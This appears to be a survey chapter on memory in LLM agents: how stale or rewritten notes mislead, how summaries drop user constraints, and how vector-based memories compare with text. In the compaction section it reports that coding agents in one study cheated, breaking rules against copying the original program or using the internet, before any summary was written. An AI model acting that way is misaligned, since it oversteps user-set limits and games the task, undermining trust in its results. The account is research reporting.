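A note that is easy to find can also do harm if it is out of date. Suppose the project has moved to Python 3.13 and nobody has updated Monday's note. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case by giving agents library documentation for the wrong version. On tasks that used Torch, a machine-learning library, agents passed 75.6% with the right documentation, 71.1% with none and 37.8% with the wrong version. For Matplotlib, a plotting library, the figures were 65.9%, 58.7% and 52.7%. Compared with having no documentation, the wrong version hurt far more than the right one helped on Torch tasks, while the two effects were about the same size for Matplotlib.

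True memories can mislead too. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, give the example of a stored note that a user has owned bitcoin since 2013. The note suggests that the user doesn't need a beginner's explanation of how to buy bitcoin. It is also on topic if the user asks what to invest in, but it is no evidence that bitcoin is a good investment.

Liu and Ding tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on four sets of 300 questions. One set had factual questions on which the user had a stored preference or belief. In another, a memory contradicted evidence that the model had in its context. A third required the model to apply a stored preference. They compared inserting the retrieved memories word for word, using no memory, and filtering the memories. When filtering, a model breaks each memory into claims and labels each claim, for instance as a verified fact or as the user's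 opinion. Fixed code then decides which claims may enter the prompt for that question.

| Result (%) | No memory | Memories inserted word for word | Memories filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 75.3 | 56.2 | 75.9 |
| Misled by a memory that contradicts the evidence | 0 | 91.7 | 84.0 |
| Personalized questions answered correctly | 1.0 | 66.3 | 60.3 |

Unfiltered memories lowered the model's score on factual questions by 19 points, and filtering them restored it. A simpler filter, which kept only memories relevant to the question, did not help with these questions at all, because the harmful memories were on the right subject. Embedding search probably also retrieves harmful memories that are on the right subject.

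When a memory contradicted the evidence, even the better filter did little to help. Liu and Ding also tried grouping the remaining memories under headings that described their possible uses. The model still followed the misleading memory more than 80% of the time. A model without memory was never misled this way, but it could answer almost none of the personalized questions.

The questions come from a benchmark designed to provoke these errors, so the figures don't show how often memory does harm in ordinary use. Liu and Ding also switched off the model's extended reasoning, which might have caught some of the contradictions. And a coding agent can often check a note against the project, for example by looking up the Python version in a configuration file before it writes the test script.

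## What is lost when notes are summarized and rewritten

A note that was accurate when written can become wrong when the agent later condenses it or merges it with others. Agents have to do this as notes pile up because the context window is finite. A program that replaces an overlong history with a shorter version may keep the original on disk, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the agent then acts on the shorter version. Working from the full history would mean condensing it again for every call. A memory store that lasts for months has the same problem once its notes no longer fit in a prompt.

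Suppose that on Monday the user had said, "Run the tests on Python 3.12 until the payments library supports 3.13." The agent's note might go through three rewrites:

1. After the session, the model writes, "Tests must run on Python 3.12 until the payments library supports 3.13."
2. A week later it merges this with a note about Node, the software that runs the project's website: "Tests: Python 3.12 (payments library). Website: Node 20."
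3. A month later it shortens the file: "The project uses Python 3.12 and Node 20."

Each version reasonably summarizes the one before, but a temporary rule about tests has become a permanent rule about the whole project. The model had only the second version when it wrote the third, so it could not have restored the condition. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes such errors as silent and compounding, with no way to recover from them once the original history is gone.

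Even a careful model would lose a lot through repeated rewriting. If each rewrite independently had a 95% chance of keeping a given condition, the condition would survive ten rewrites with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ and fifty with probability 0.08.

### Rules that drop out of summaries

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) counted such losses within long coding sessions. Their agents had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The first message gave three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Whenever the context reached a set size, the model wrote a summary that replaced the whole history. The summary instructions asked for constraints that should persist.

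The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules out of three, and the tenth left out 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The GPT models also summarized more often, so part of the rise may come from their making up a larger share of the tenth summaries.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Of 269 constraints users had given, 81% were still in the next summary. The summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its code to see what it was building, but the code usually contains no trace of a request to stay out of a certain folder.

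These losses barely affected benchmark scores. Frequent summarizing made no measurable difference to the quality of work from the two models with million-token context windows. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult didn't raise scores either. The rules missing from the summaries don't explain when agents began to cheat, because the agents had started breaking rules before the first summary.

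### Worse at puzzles it had already solved

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies notes that agents build up over many tasks. Its main test uses puzzles in which the model sees pairs of coloured grids and writes a Python function that turns each input grid into its output grid, for example by erasing everything except the largest shape. The puzzles belong to six families, which differ in how the rule for changing the grid picks out shapes. The researchers could supply a correct solution to every puzzle, so failed attempts could not explain bad notes.

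The experiment compared two ways of writing notes from the same solved puzzles. In the first, the model read all the puzzles and wrote its notes once. In the second, it received the puzzles in small batches and updated its notes after each batch. As a control, the unedited solved puzzles were put into the prompt.

GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of the puzzles without any memory. After ten rounds of streamed updates on those same puzzles, its accuracy on them was about 54%. With notes written in one pass, it still solved 18 of the 19. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the experiments section gives it as the accuracy.

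The starting score of 100% probably exaggerates the fall, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and its results vary from one attempt to the next. In ten reruns, accuracy on the 19 puzzles averaged 70.0% with one-pass notes and 55.8% with streamed notes.

A test on 33 puzzles has a more realistic baseline. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each puzzle at least some of the time, with a mean accuracy of 58.5% over ten runs. With streamed notes, its accuracy fell to 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. By then, it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs.

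The unedited solutions did much better. On new puzzles from the same families, GPT-5.4 got 38.6% right without memory and 76.6% with the solutions in its prompt. Its accuracy with the solutions did not decline as more of them accumulated. Prompt length doesn't explain the problems with notes, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

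Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. On a simulated shopping site, a system that distils its records into workflows succeeded 64% of the time with notes from 8 examples and 20% of the time with notes from 128, the same rate as with no memory. Each of the seven published memory systems they tested declined from its best score in at least one setting.

They also gave a general coding agent, OpenCode, full control over its own memory, so it could inspect, revise and delete notes. Each model ran with its maximum reasoning budget.

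| Model | Accuracy without memory (%) | Best accuracy (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The test had 50 puzzles, so each was worth two points. Because the best score is the highest of several checkpoints, some decline from it would be likely by chance alone, but chance is a poor explanation for drops of 22 points. Claude Sonnet 5 lost ten points from its peak but still finished above its starting score, so its memory helped overall.

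### Which step does the damage

To find out what goes wrong in an update, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do with its notes. In each version of the experiment below, the model had to update its notes after every puzzle.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0 |
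| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the unedited solutions instead of notes | 76.6 |

These figures only weakly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning rewrites gained about 7 points, which is no more than the rewriting version usually varies between runs. Also hiding the old notes gained another 20. Even when the model couldn't edit its old notes, flaws in them seem to have distorted how it condensed new puzzles.

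Hiding the existing notes from the model isn't a practical remedy, because the model then can't tell what it has already written down. With eight puzzles per update, its store grew to almost four times the text and eventually overflowed the context window. Updating less often is easier. With 32 puzzles per update, the rewriting version finished at 59.0%.

Zhang and colleagues say some information was also lost the first time the model condensed a puzzle, since even the best notes scored below the unedited solutions. But those solutions were working code, and unedited records in ordinary language scored 70.4%, almost the same as the best notes. The gap of a few points between the notes and the solutions may therefore reflect the value of code more than any harm from condensing.

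One of the three causes of failure visible in the notes was that the model often merged lessons from puzzles that didn't belong together. In one run, it combined 19 puzzles from all six families into a single note about finding a frame, erasing it and hollowing out the shapes inside. The model then faced a puzzle that only required erasing one colour. It followed the note and got none of the ten test grids right, although it got all ten right without memory.

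Rewriting also removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as in the Python example. One note began as a rule for keeping the shapes inside a frame and sometimes mirroring them. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the final one replaced recolouring with shifting. After GPT-5-nano repeatedly rewrote a good set of notes for a household text game, 21 of the 38 notes opened with advice to light objects with a desk lamp, which matters in only one of the game's six types of task. A useful tip about cooling and cleaning objects had disappeared.

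The last cause was overly narrow experience. When all the puzzles came from one family, the notes fitted those puzzles so closely that the model could solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

### What condensed notes are good for

Zhang and colleagues expect agents to need condensed knowledge eventually, because raw histories grow without limit and an agent can't easily combine lessons scattered across hundreds of transcripts. They advise writing this knowledge selectively and preserving the records it came from.

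Distilled lessons also had the best score in two of seven comparisons, each of which paired a model with either the household game or a set of simulated phone and computer apps. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the app tasks, distilled lessons scored 74% and the best alternative scored 70%. The "raw" side was itself lightly condensed, because a model had summarized each episode once. The comparisons are therefore evidence against merging and rewriting notes, but they provide little evidence about how much information a single summary loses.

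Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested single summaries more directly in *Beyond Retrieval*. They stored 623 records of successfully completed computer tasks and created 2,391 new tasks, most of which needed a similar procedure with different names, dates or files. For each new task, the program selected one record and gave it to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in one of three forms. These included a generic summary, written before the new task existed, and a tailored note, written from the full record once the task was known. The tailored note listed the steps to reuse, the details to look up again, when the procedure applies and what to check.

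| What the agent received | Tasks completed (%) | Tokens used per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4 | 15,200 |
| Generic summary | 47.9 | 8,100 |
| Full record | 51.6 | 18,400 |
| Tailored note | 62.3 | 9,400 |

The full record beat the generic summary overall, but not when the record was very long or many details had changed. With the largest changes, the full record was only 2 points better than no memory, while the generic summary was 5 points better and the tailored note 20. Agents with the full record repeated an outdated detail in 47% of those tasks, compared with 11% for agents with the tailored note.

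Condensing can therefore help a great deal when the model works from the original record and writes the note for a known purpose. Errors also can't accumulate from one note to the next, because the program writes a new note from the record each time. This only works if the full record still exists, and Li and colleagues advise keeping it in storage.

A summary is written before anyone knows what later questions it will have to answer. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that consolidation can drop the names, dates and identifiers that a later search needs to match, so even a well-written note may be impossible to find. *AMA-Bench* (2026) reports a related problem with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from its input. On records of agents' actions, using the raw data instead could improve results significantly.

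### Facts that stop being true

Keeping every record unchanged causes a different problem when the recorded facts change. If a project switches Python versions, an append-only store will contain records of both the old version and the new one. This problem doesn't arise with a grid puzzle, where an old solution remains useful because the underlying rule stays the same.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated a stream of 160 tasks in which the agent had to choose the right tool. Partway through, the correct choices reversed without warning. During the reversal, an agent with append-only memory succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. The old records were on topic and had been reliable, so the agent followed them and chose the wrong tool more often than it would have without them. A version with real files and software tools gave nearly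 the same figures.

TEPA, the system they propose, gives each record a key for what it is about and a value for what it claims. It counts the later observations that support the claim, $s$, and those that contradict it, $f$, and estimates the chance that the record still holds as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA retires a record with at least five observations if $q$ falls below 0.3. This rule alone would be slow, since a record with 10 confirmations would need 25 contradictions. A second rule therefore retires a record when its recent success rate falls below 0.34. Retired records go to an archive that ordinary searches exclude. TEPA succeeded in 95.0% of tasks during the reversal, and its errors came mostly in the first few tasks, before enough contradictions had accumulated.

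Those tests used fixed code rather than a language model to make the choices, so they show what a stale record does to an agent that trusts it. A language model might sometimes notice the conflict. Append-only memory did worse in another simulation, in which users change their preferences. It scored 13.8% during the reversal, compared with 83.7% for no memory. In that simulation, a version of TEPA that also tests new records before using them did no better overall than no memory.

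Zhou and colleagues did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a set of questions about facts that change over time. Append-only memory answered 58.3% correctly, and TEPA answered 89.0%. Replacing the old value with the newest one also scored 89.0%, so TEPA's counting added nothing when the text stated the new fact outright. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 4% and append-only memory scored 8%. With a much longer history, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory scored 35%.

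TEPA also depends on recognizing when two records concern the same thing. Corrupting 20% of the keys lowered its success during the reversal from 95.0% to 77.7%. Real notes would often be harder to match than these records. For example, "Tests need Python 3.12" and "we moved everything up a version last week" conflict but share few words.

### Separating bad writing from bad reading

When an agent gives a wrong answer about something it was told, it may never have stored the fact, the search may have missed the note, or the model may have had the note in its prompt and ignored it. A test that scores only the final answer doesn't show which of these happened. *MEMAUDIT* (Bhargava and Barrento, 2026) scores the stored notes before any search or answer.

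Their method fixes a list of possible notes, the length of each, a storage budget $B$, and the pieces of information that future questions will need. Each piece $r$ has a weight $w_r$, and $a_{ur}$ measures how fully note $u$ covers it, from 0 to 1. The value of a store $X$ is

$$F(X) = \sum_r w_r \min\Big(1, \sum_{u \in X} a_{ur}\Big)$$

so a second copy of the same information adds nothing. The score is $F(X)$ divided by the value of the best store that fits the budget, which an exact search can find because the list is finite.

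One of their examples is a user who asks for vegetarian meals when travelling and later becomes pescatarian. Suppose the agent can store only seven words, and future questions need two equally important pieces of information, the current diet and the fact that the old one no longer applies. The notes "User prefers vegetarian meals" and "User is pescatarian" use all seven words but cover only the current diet, so they would score 0.5. The single note "User is now pescatarian, no longer vegetarian" is just as long and covers both.

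In simulated histories, Bhargava and Barrento removed every note recording that something was no longer true. Even the best store of the remaining notes reached only 52% of the full optimum on a very tight budget and 82% on the loosest budget they report. An agent that saves only positive facts would lose this information however well it searched.

They also scored notes from real memory systems on 87 conversation excerpts, with a budget of 100 words. Mem0's notes scored 0.43 when the researchers used a simple measure of importance to choose which to keep, but the best selection from the same notes would have scored 0.89. Mem0 had therefore extracted most of the useful information, and the loss came from choosing what to keep. For Letta, which grew out of MemGPT, the scores were 0.73 and 0.77. A third system, A-Mem, scored zero because its full notes were far too long for the budget. These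 scores are a poor guide to which product is best, because the researchers did the trimming themselves and none of the systems was designed for a 100-word limit.

A good score means that the information is in the store, but an agent may still not act on it. How the solver read its notes probably affected the grid-puzzle results too. Zhang and colleagues put every note into the prompt, so failed searches can't explain the errors. When they used an automatic method to improve the solver's instructions, accuracy with one set of badly degraded notes rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The new instructions were to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

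## Memory stored as vectors beside the model

Instead of shortening its notes and choosing which words to drop, an agent could store vectors, either the ones the model computes as it reads the full text or a smaller set from a trained encoder. In a later session, the program feeds these vectors into the model in place of the text. The main model's weights change little or not at all, and developers hope that a few vectors can hold more information than the same number of words.

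### Saving the key-value cache

The simplest version needs no training. On Monday the program saves to disk the keys and values that the model computed for the user's notes, and on Thursday it loads them back. The model then responds as if the notes were at the start of its prompt, but it doesn't have to process them again.

The difficulty is that cached keys and values take up far more space than text. In the 80-layer model from the earlier comparison with adapters, they take up about 328 KB per token, so the cache for 2,000 tokens of notes is about 655 MB. The same notes stored as text take up roughly 8 KB, about 80,000 times less. The sentence about Python 3.12 is about a dozen tokens long, so its cache would be nearly 4 MB. Caches for a million users with 2,000 tokens each would total 655 TB.

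Loading a stored cache shortens the user's wait because the model doesn't have to process the text again. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so 2,000 tokens in a model with 70 billion weights take 280 trillion operations. Hardware that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need 0.7 seconds, while a drive that reads 5 GB a second would load the 655 MB cache in 0.13 seconds. Providers keep caches for minutes or hours because the time saved is worthwhile for a prompt that a program resends every few seconds. For notes that a user needs once a week, it is a small benefit for 655 MB of storage.

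Caches are also hard to edit or combine. Each token's vectors depend on its position and on all the tokens before it, so changing the first line of the notes makes the rest of the cache outdated. If the program processes two notes separately, both caches start at position one, and neither reflects the other note.

Yan, Mao and Guo (2026) tested such joined memories in *MemDefrag*. They ran passages of up to 512 tokens through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, saved the vectors from every layer, and joined them. As the store grew to twenty passages, accuracy on questions from the NaturalQA dataset fell from 73.2% to 9.4%, below the 14.6% the model scored with no memory. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to mismatched positions, although the nineteen irrelevant passages must also have drawn some of the model's attention.

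### Compressing a prompt into gist tokens

If a cache is too big, a model can learn to pack the same content into fewer positions. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained a model to do this on examples consisting of an instruction, one or more special gist tokens, and the input to work on. They let the input attend to the gist tokens but blocked its usual direct access to the instruction, so the model could follow the instruction only if the gist tokens' keys and values carried it.

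After training, the program runs a new instruction through the model once, saves the keys and values of the gist tokens, and throws the rest away. Later calls start from the saved vectors.

A single gist token replaced instructions that averaged up to 26 tokens. ChatGPT compared each answer produced with the gist token to one from a model given the full instruction, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. On human-written instructions, which differed most from the training data, LLaMA-7B scored 45.8% and FLAN-T5-XXL, with 11 billion weights, scored 42.5%.

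Mu and colleagues also tried replacing each instruction with a single token of ordinary text. For example, "Write a letter to your boss asking for an increase in salary" became "salary". With this method, LLaMA-7B won only 24.6% of comparisons on the hand-written instructions, hardly more than the 22.2% it won with no instruction. A trained vector is therefore far better than a word when only one token is allowed. But these instructions were short and asked for familiar kinds of work. A vector may not need to hold much information to identify a task the model already knows, whereas a new fact about a user has to be stored in full.

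The compression factor is also a ratio of tokens, not bytes. In the 80-layer model, one gist token would still take up 328 KB, about 3,000 times as much as the 26 tokens of text it replaces.

### Longer texts: AutoCompressors and the in-context autoencoder

*Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (2023) introduced AutoCompressors, which process longer texts in segments. The model reads the first segment and produces a set of summary vectors. It then reads the second segment along with these vectors, produces more, and continues this way to the end of the text. Training teaches the model to predict the text of each segment with the help of the vectors from earlier ones. A program can then store the vectors and put them before any later prompt.

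In tests on OPT models of up to 2.7 billion weights and a Llama model of 7 billion, the vectors left out some information the model could use when it had the full text. Adding more vectors didn't always help. The researchers suspected that the model could usually predict the next word from the nearby text, so training did little to make it store useful information in the vectors. Differentiable neural computers had a similar problem, since the controller could improve early in training without using its memory.

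Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, removed the nearby text. Their system, ICAE, uses an unmodified Llama model as the decoder and the same model with a LoRA adapter as the encoder. ICAE appends 128 special tokens to a passage of up to 512 tokens, runs it through the encoder, and keeps the 128 output vectors. It later feeds these to the decoder where word vectors normally enter. Each one is a single vector, whereas a gist token has a set of vectors for every layer.

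Ge and colleagues first trained the encoder on large amounts of ordinary text. The decoder had to reproduce or continue each passage from the vectors alone. They then trained the encoder on 240,000 examples of passages with requests and answers. Training changed only the adapter and the special tokens, which added about 1% to the model's weights.

After the first stage, the decoder could reproduce normal passages of 512 tokens almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.3 out of 100. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The few errors resembled those a person makes when reciting from memory. For example, the decoder changed "The results prove" to "The experimental evidence proves".

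Ge and colleagues then scrambled a normal passage by adding 1 to every token's ID. The BLEU score fell to 3.5, and for random tokens it was 0.2. The encoder evidently saves space by leaving out what the decoder can predict, as ordinary compression software does. An agent's notes contain many unpredictable details, such as file paths, version numbers and customer IDs, so they would probably compress worse than the normal passages in this test.

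The vectors were less useful for answering requests than the near-perfect copies suggest. GPT-4 compared Llama-2-7b-chat's answers from 128 vectors with the same model's answers from the original 512 tokens. The answers from vectors won 19.6% of comparisons, lost 45.4% and tied the rest. With 256 vectors, half the number of tokens, wins and losses were about even. *KV-Distill* (2025), which proposes another compression method, likewise notes that ICAE performs worse than uncompressed text and does poorly at high compression ratios.

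### A trained cache for one text

Gist tokens and ICAE are trained once and can then compress any new text quickly. *Cartridges* (2025) instead leaves the model unchanged and trains a small cache for one body of text. The program prompts a model to write practice questions about the text. Some ask for a name, date or number that appears only there. Others require the model to combine a fact from the text with one it already knows, such as the spouse of a chief executive mentioned in the text. Gradient descent then changes the vectors in the cache until the model answers from them as it would from the full text.

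This resembles the per-user adapters of Fang and colleagues, except that it produces a cache instead of changing the weights. It suits a long document that rarely changes and that many people will ask about. A user's notes are usually short and change every few days, and each change would require more training.

### Pools that replace their own contents

*MEMORYLLM* (2024) describes a system designed for a steady flow of new information. It gives every layer of the model a pool of vectors, and each new token can attend to the whole pool. To store a passage, the program runs it through the model together with the last few vectors in the pool. The outputs at the final positions become new vectors, which the program appends after deleting the same number of old ones at random. The pool changes with every passage while the model's weights stay the same. (In Titans, by contrast, some of the weights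 change.)

In the version built on Llama-3.1-8B, the pool has 12,800 vectors per layer, and each passage of 512 tokens adds 256. Every update therefore deletes 2% of the pool, and the share of a passage's vectors left after $n$ more updates is on average

$$\left(1 - \frac{256}{12{,}800}\right)^n = 0.98^n$$

After 10 updates 82% remain, and after 50 updates 36%. A successor, *M+* (2025), adds a long-term store. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) explains that the program keeps the vectors that drop out of the pool and brings back the most relevant ones when a question arrives. M+ trains a retriever along with the model to find them.

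Yan and colleagues tested both systems against their own, MemDefrag, which stores one vector per token in each layer and needs no training. They found that in layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 20 passages stored, the passage containing the answer received the most attention from the question 86% of the time. MemDefrag uses attention in this layer to rank the passages, keeps the top few, and places the most relevant one next to the question. All three systems could store up to 12,800 vectors per layer.

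| Correct answers on NaturalQA (%) | 10 passages stored | 30 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM | 23.4 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| M+ | 26.2 | 21.0 | 17.6 |
| MemDefrag, best passage only | 66.0 | 63.2 | 43.0 |

Yan and colleagues attribute MemoryLLM's poor accuracy with only ten passages to information lost in the two-to-one compression and to the lack of a way to pick out the right passage. Random deletion can't explain it, since over 80% of even the oldest passage's vectors would still have been there. MemDefrag's accuracy fell later, after its store filled up and it began to delete the vectors of easily predicted words. Its lead was much smaller on longer documents. On HotpotQA, for example, its answers contained the correct phrase 39.0% of the time, compared with 38.0% for M+.

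At two bytes per number, a pool of 12,800 vectors in each of the model's 32 layers takes up about 3.4 GB. MemDefrag uses that space to store what would be about 50 KB of text. The paper's main tests compare MemDefrag with other pools, but an ordinary search program could also pick one passage out of fifty and insert its 512 tokens into the prompt, with no mismatched positions.

### NextMem turns vectors back into text

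Most of these systems give the model vectors and never convert them back into text. NextMem, by Zhang and colleagues, aims to produce vectors that a decoder can turn back into the original passage. Its encoder and decoder are two adapters on Qwen3-8B.

Training starts with text alone, and the model learns to repeat a passage after a marker. The next stage replaces the first 16 tokens of the passage with one vector, and the model must still reproduce the missing words. The stage after that replaces 32 tokens with two vectors, and so on until 15 vectors stand for 240 tokens. These later stages update only the encoder. When the researchers instead trained on all 15 vectors at once, every reported score fell, including BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. Word overlap on RACE, a set of English exam passages, dropped from 0.86 to 0.74.

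NextMem reproduced text much better than ICAE did in the same tests. Its BLEU scores, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.70 on RACE to 0.96 on sentences from HotpotQA, while ICAE's ranged from 0.35 to 0.58. ICAE used 128 vectors but ran on an older model, Mistral-7B. The tests also used the version of ICAE tuned for answering requests, which may explain why it scored so far below the 99.3 out of 100 that Ge and colleagues reported before that tuning.

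A good copy turned out to be different from a useful memory. Zhang and colleagues asked questions about the stored passages and gave the model either the vectors themselves or the text decoded from them:

| Correct answers (%) | HotpotQA | SQuAD | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 93.5 | 93.4 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| Text decoded from NextMem's vectors | 80.7 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
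| NextMem's vectors used directly | 51.8 | 32.2 | 28.7 | 19.7 |
| ICAE's vectors used directly | 85.7 | 77.8 | 54.1 | 49.7 |

NextMem's vectors are decoded back into text before the model reads them, so the prompt is as long as it would have been with a text note. The answers are 13 to 18 points worse. The vectors also take up more disk space than text. Fifteen vectors of 4,096 numbers take up 123 KB, or about 35 KB after Zhang and colleagues cut most of the numbers to four bits, while 240 tokens of text take up about 1 KB. The vectors can also serve as a search index. For HotpotQA questions, a correct passage was among the top five results 72% of the time, compared with 96% for a specialized embedding model.

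The errors in decoded text are easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues tested NextMem on descriptions of an invented woman called Alice. It reproduced a 91-word version almost unchanged. At 190 words, close to the limit it had trained on, the decoded text changed Alice's city from Los Angeles to San Francisco and her cat to a rabbit. A 263-word version, well over the limit, ended by saying that Alice was severely allergic to peanuts, but the decoded text ended with "She has no dietary restrictions." A badly shortened note often has a visible gap, but this sentence is fluent, so somebody checking the memory through the decoder would have no reason to doubt it.

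### Memorilla waits for the question

ICAE and NextMem compress a text before anyone asks a question about it, as a summary does, whereas *Memorilla* compresses after the question arrives. A frozen embedding model first turns each piece of a document collection into one vector, as it would for a search index. When a question arrives, a trained module combines the question's vector with 16 learned starting vectors. Each of the 16 attends to all the stored vectors, not only the closest matches. A final step converts the results to the form of Qwen3-8B's word vectors, and the program places them before the question.

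This system gives the language model converted search vectors instead of text, whereas an ordinary text memory uses such vectors only for search. Only the conversion module, which has 194 million weights, is trained. It was trained first on 3.3 million general examples and then on the training portions of the eight benchmarks used for testing.

With Qwen3-8B as the reader, Memorilla had the best average on those benchmarks. On FactKG, which tests whether a model can tell if a claim agrees with a knowledge base, it got 84.3% right, compared with 80.4% for Qwen3-8B with all the documents in its prompt. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests whether a model can apply preferences that users revealed in past chats, Memorilla scored 44.6%, the next best system 30.9%, and the model without any documents 25.6%. With 512 documents, Memorilla answered in 0.74 seconds, while reading all of them took 19.9 seconds.

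Memorilla lost on three benchmarks, most clearly on PubMedQA, where it scored 59% and five text-based or compressed alternatives scored 67% to 69%. The four medical abstracts in that test come to only 324 tokens, so there was hardly anything to gain from compressing them.

Some of Memorilla's lead probably comes from training on the benchmarks, since the text systems used Qwen3-8B without that training. The module may also help combine facts scattered through many documents. On FactKG, its lead over ordinary text retrieval grew from 4.2 points for claims about one person or thing to 7.6 points for claims about four or more.

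In a text-game experiment, an agent received its full history as text along with eight memory vectors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct read both, and the memory module learned from whether the agent won. The agent won 37.5% of games at least once in three attempts, up from 25.0% with text alone, mainly because it got stuck in loops less often. With an untrained module, the figure fell to 22.5%.

### How much of the gain comes from training

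Two other papers also report large advantages over text. *MemGen* (2025) adds an adapter that reads the model's internal state partway through its reasoning and generates a fixed number of vectors for the model to use. Much of these vectors' content comes from the adapter's weights, so MemGen is partly parametric memory.

*Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) compared MemGen with four memory systems that store structured text. On Qwen3-8B, MemGen's average accuracy over three sets of questions about long documents was 54.6%, and the best of the four scored 43.3%. But the same model scored 54.7% just by reading the documents. With two smaller models, MemGen was also no more accurate than plain reading, although the wording of its answers was closer to the reference answers. The text systems may have been poorly suited to the task, since ordinary retrieval scored only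 16.4%.

The researchers' own system scored highest in that comparison, at 63.3%. It searches with vectors but then gives the model a short list of facts in words. The researchers describe it as a combination of latent and explicit memory, but under the definition used here it is plain-text memory with a trained index.

*ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of training from the effect of vectors more carefully. The system stores the last few internal vectors of each piece of text. When a question arrives, a small network sets how many vectors, from 0 to 20, each retrieved piece may contribute. For a question about how meditation had helped a user to study, the network gave few vectors to passages about study groups, which the search had ranked highly, and more to lower-ranked passages about stress and concentration.

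With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ElasticMem averaged 83% on four sets of questions about past conversations, compared with 67% for MemGen, 60% for M+ and 43% for the best of seven text systems. It also led on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model that reads the vectors has its own trained adapter, so it isn't completely frozen. To find out whether this training explained the result, Feng and colleagues trained the same model to answer from text memory as well:

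| Memory and training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct on LoCoMo (%) | Household tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, trained on example answers | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| Text, trained by trial and reward | 65.0 | 42.0 |
| Text, same with a larger adapter | 68.2 | 44.9 |
| Vectors, without a learned conversion step | 73.9 | 46.0 |
| Vectors, full ElasticMem | 84.1 | 52.9 |

The best of the seven text systems scored 42% on LoCoMo. Training a model to use text raised this to 68% and closed about three-fifths of the gap to ElasticMem. The remaining 16 points are a real advantage for ElasticMem on this test, but they could come from its search method or flexible allocation as well as from its use of vectors.

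### The same budget in words and in vectors

A fair comparison of the two forms gives both the same amount of room in the context window. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct in *Balancing Memory Pathways*. For text memory, they trained the model to answer questions from a summary of a document. For latent memory, they appended special tokens to the document, kept the keys and values of those tokens in every layer, and trained the model to answer from them. They repeated the comparison at several memory sizes.

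Text had the larger advantage when the answer appeared word for word in the document and when one piece of evidence was enough. Vectors were more competitive when the model had to infer the answer or combine several pieces of evidence. Lee and colleagues present these results as a graph of relative performance, which is better evidence that the kind of question matters than of any exact margin.

Attention is a likely reason for text's strength. If a summary contains "3.12", those tokens have their own positions in the prompt, so the model can find and copy them. A latent slot encodes many facts in the same numbers, so an exact string may come out as a similar one, as when a Tesla Model 3 became a Model S in the description of Alice.

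A text summary is weaker when a question requires combining evidence. Its writer must decide in advance which facts to include, and leaves out those that seem minor. Vectors can keep some information about many facts, and can store a relationship between two passages without stating it. Memorilla's results fit this explanation. On questions about novels and film scripts, it beat retrieved text when the question began with "why" or "how" but lost when it began with "who" or "which".

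The training may also have favoured the vectors. Gradients from errors in the answers could pass back through the vectors and change how the model wrote them. For text, Lee and colleagues describe training only the model that reads the summary. Choosing a word is a discrete step that blocks gradients, so nothing in this setup trained the summarizer to select the facts needed to answer the questions.

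Since each form did better on different questions, Lee and colleagues gave the model both. The budgets in this test were unequal, at 8,000 tokens of text and 128 latent slots. Accuracy was 25.9% with text alone and 24.1% with both. Always using whichever memory led to the right answer would have given 32.0%. After ordinary training the model was ignoring the vectors, and replacing them with vectors from an unrelated document raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

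To remedy this, the researchers made one memory useless during part of the training. For questions with a word-for-word answer, they swapped in vectors from another document, so that only the text could help. For the rest, they swapped the text instead. Accuracy rose to 28.6%, and the model now did 4.7 points worse without the right vectors. Swapping at random gave no improvement.

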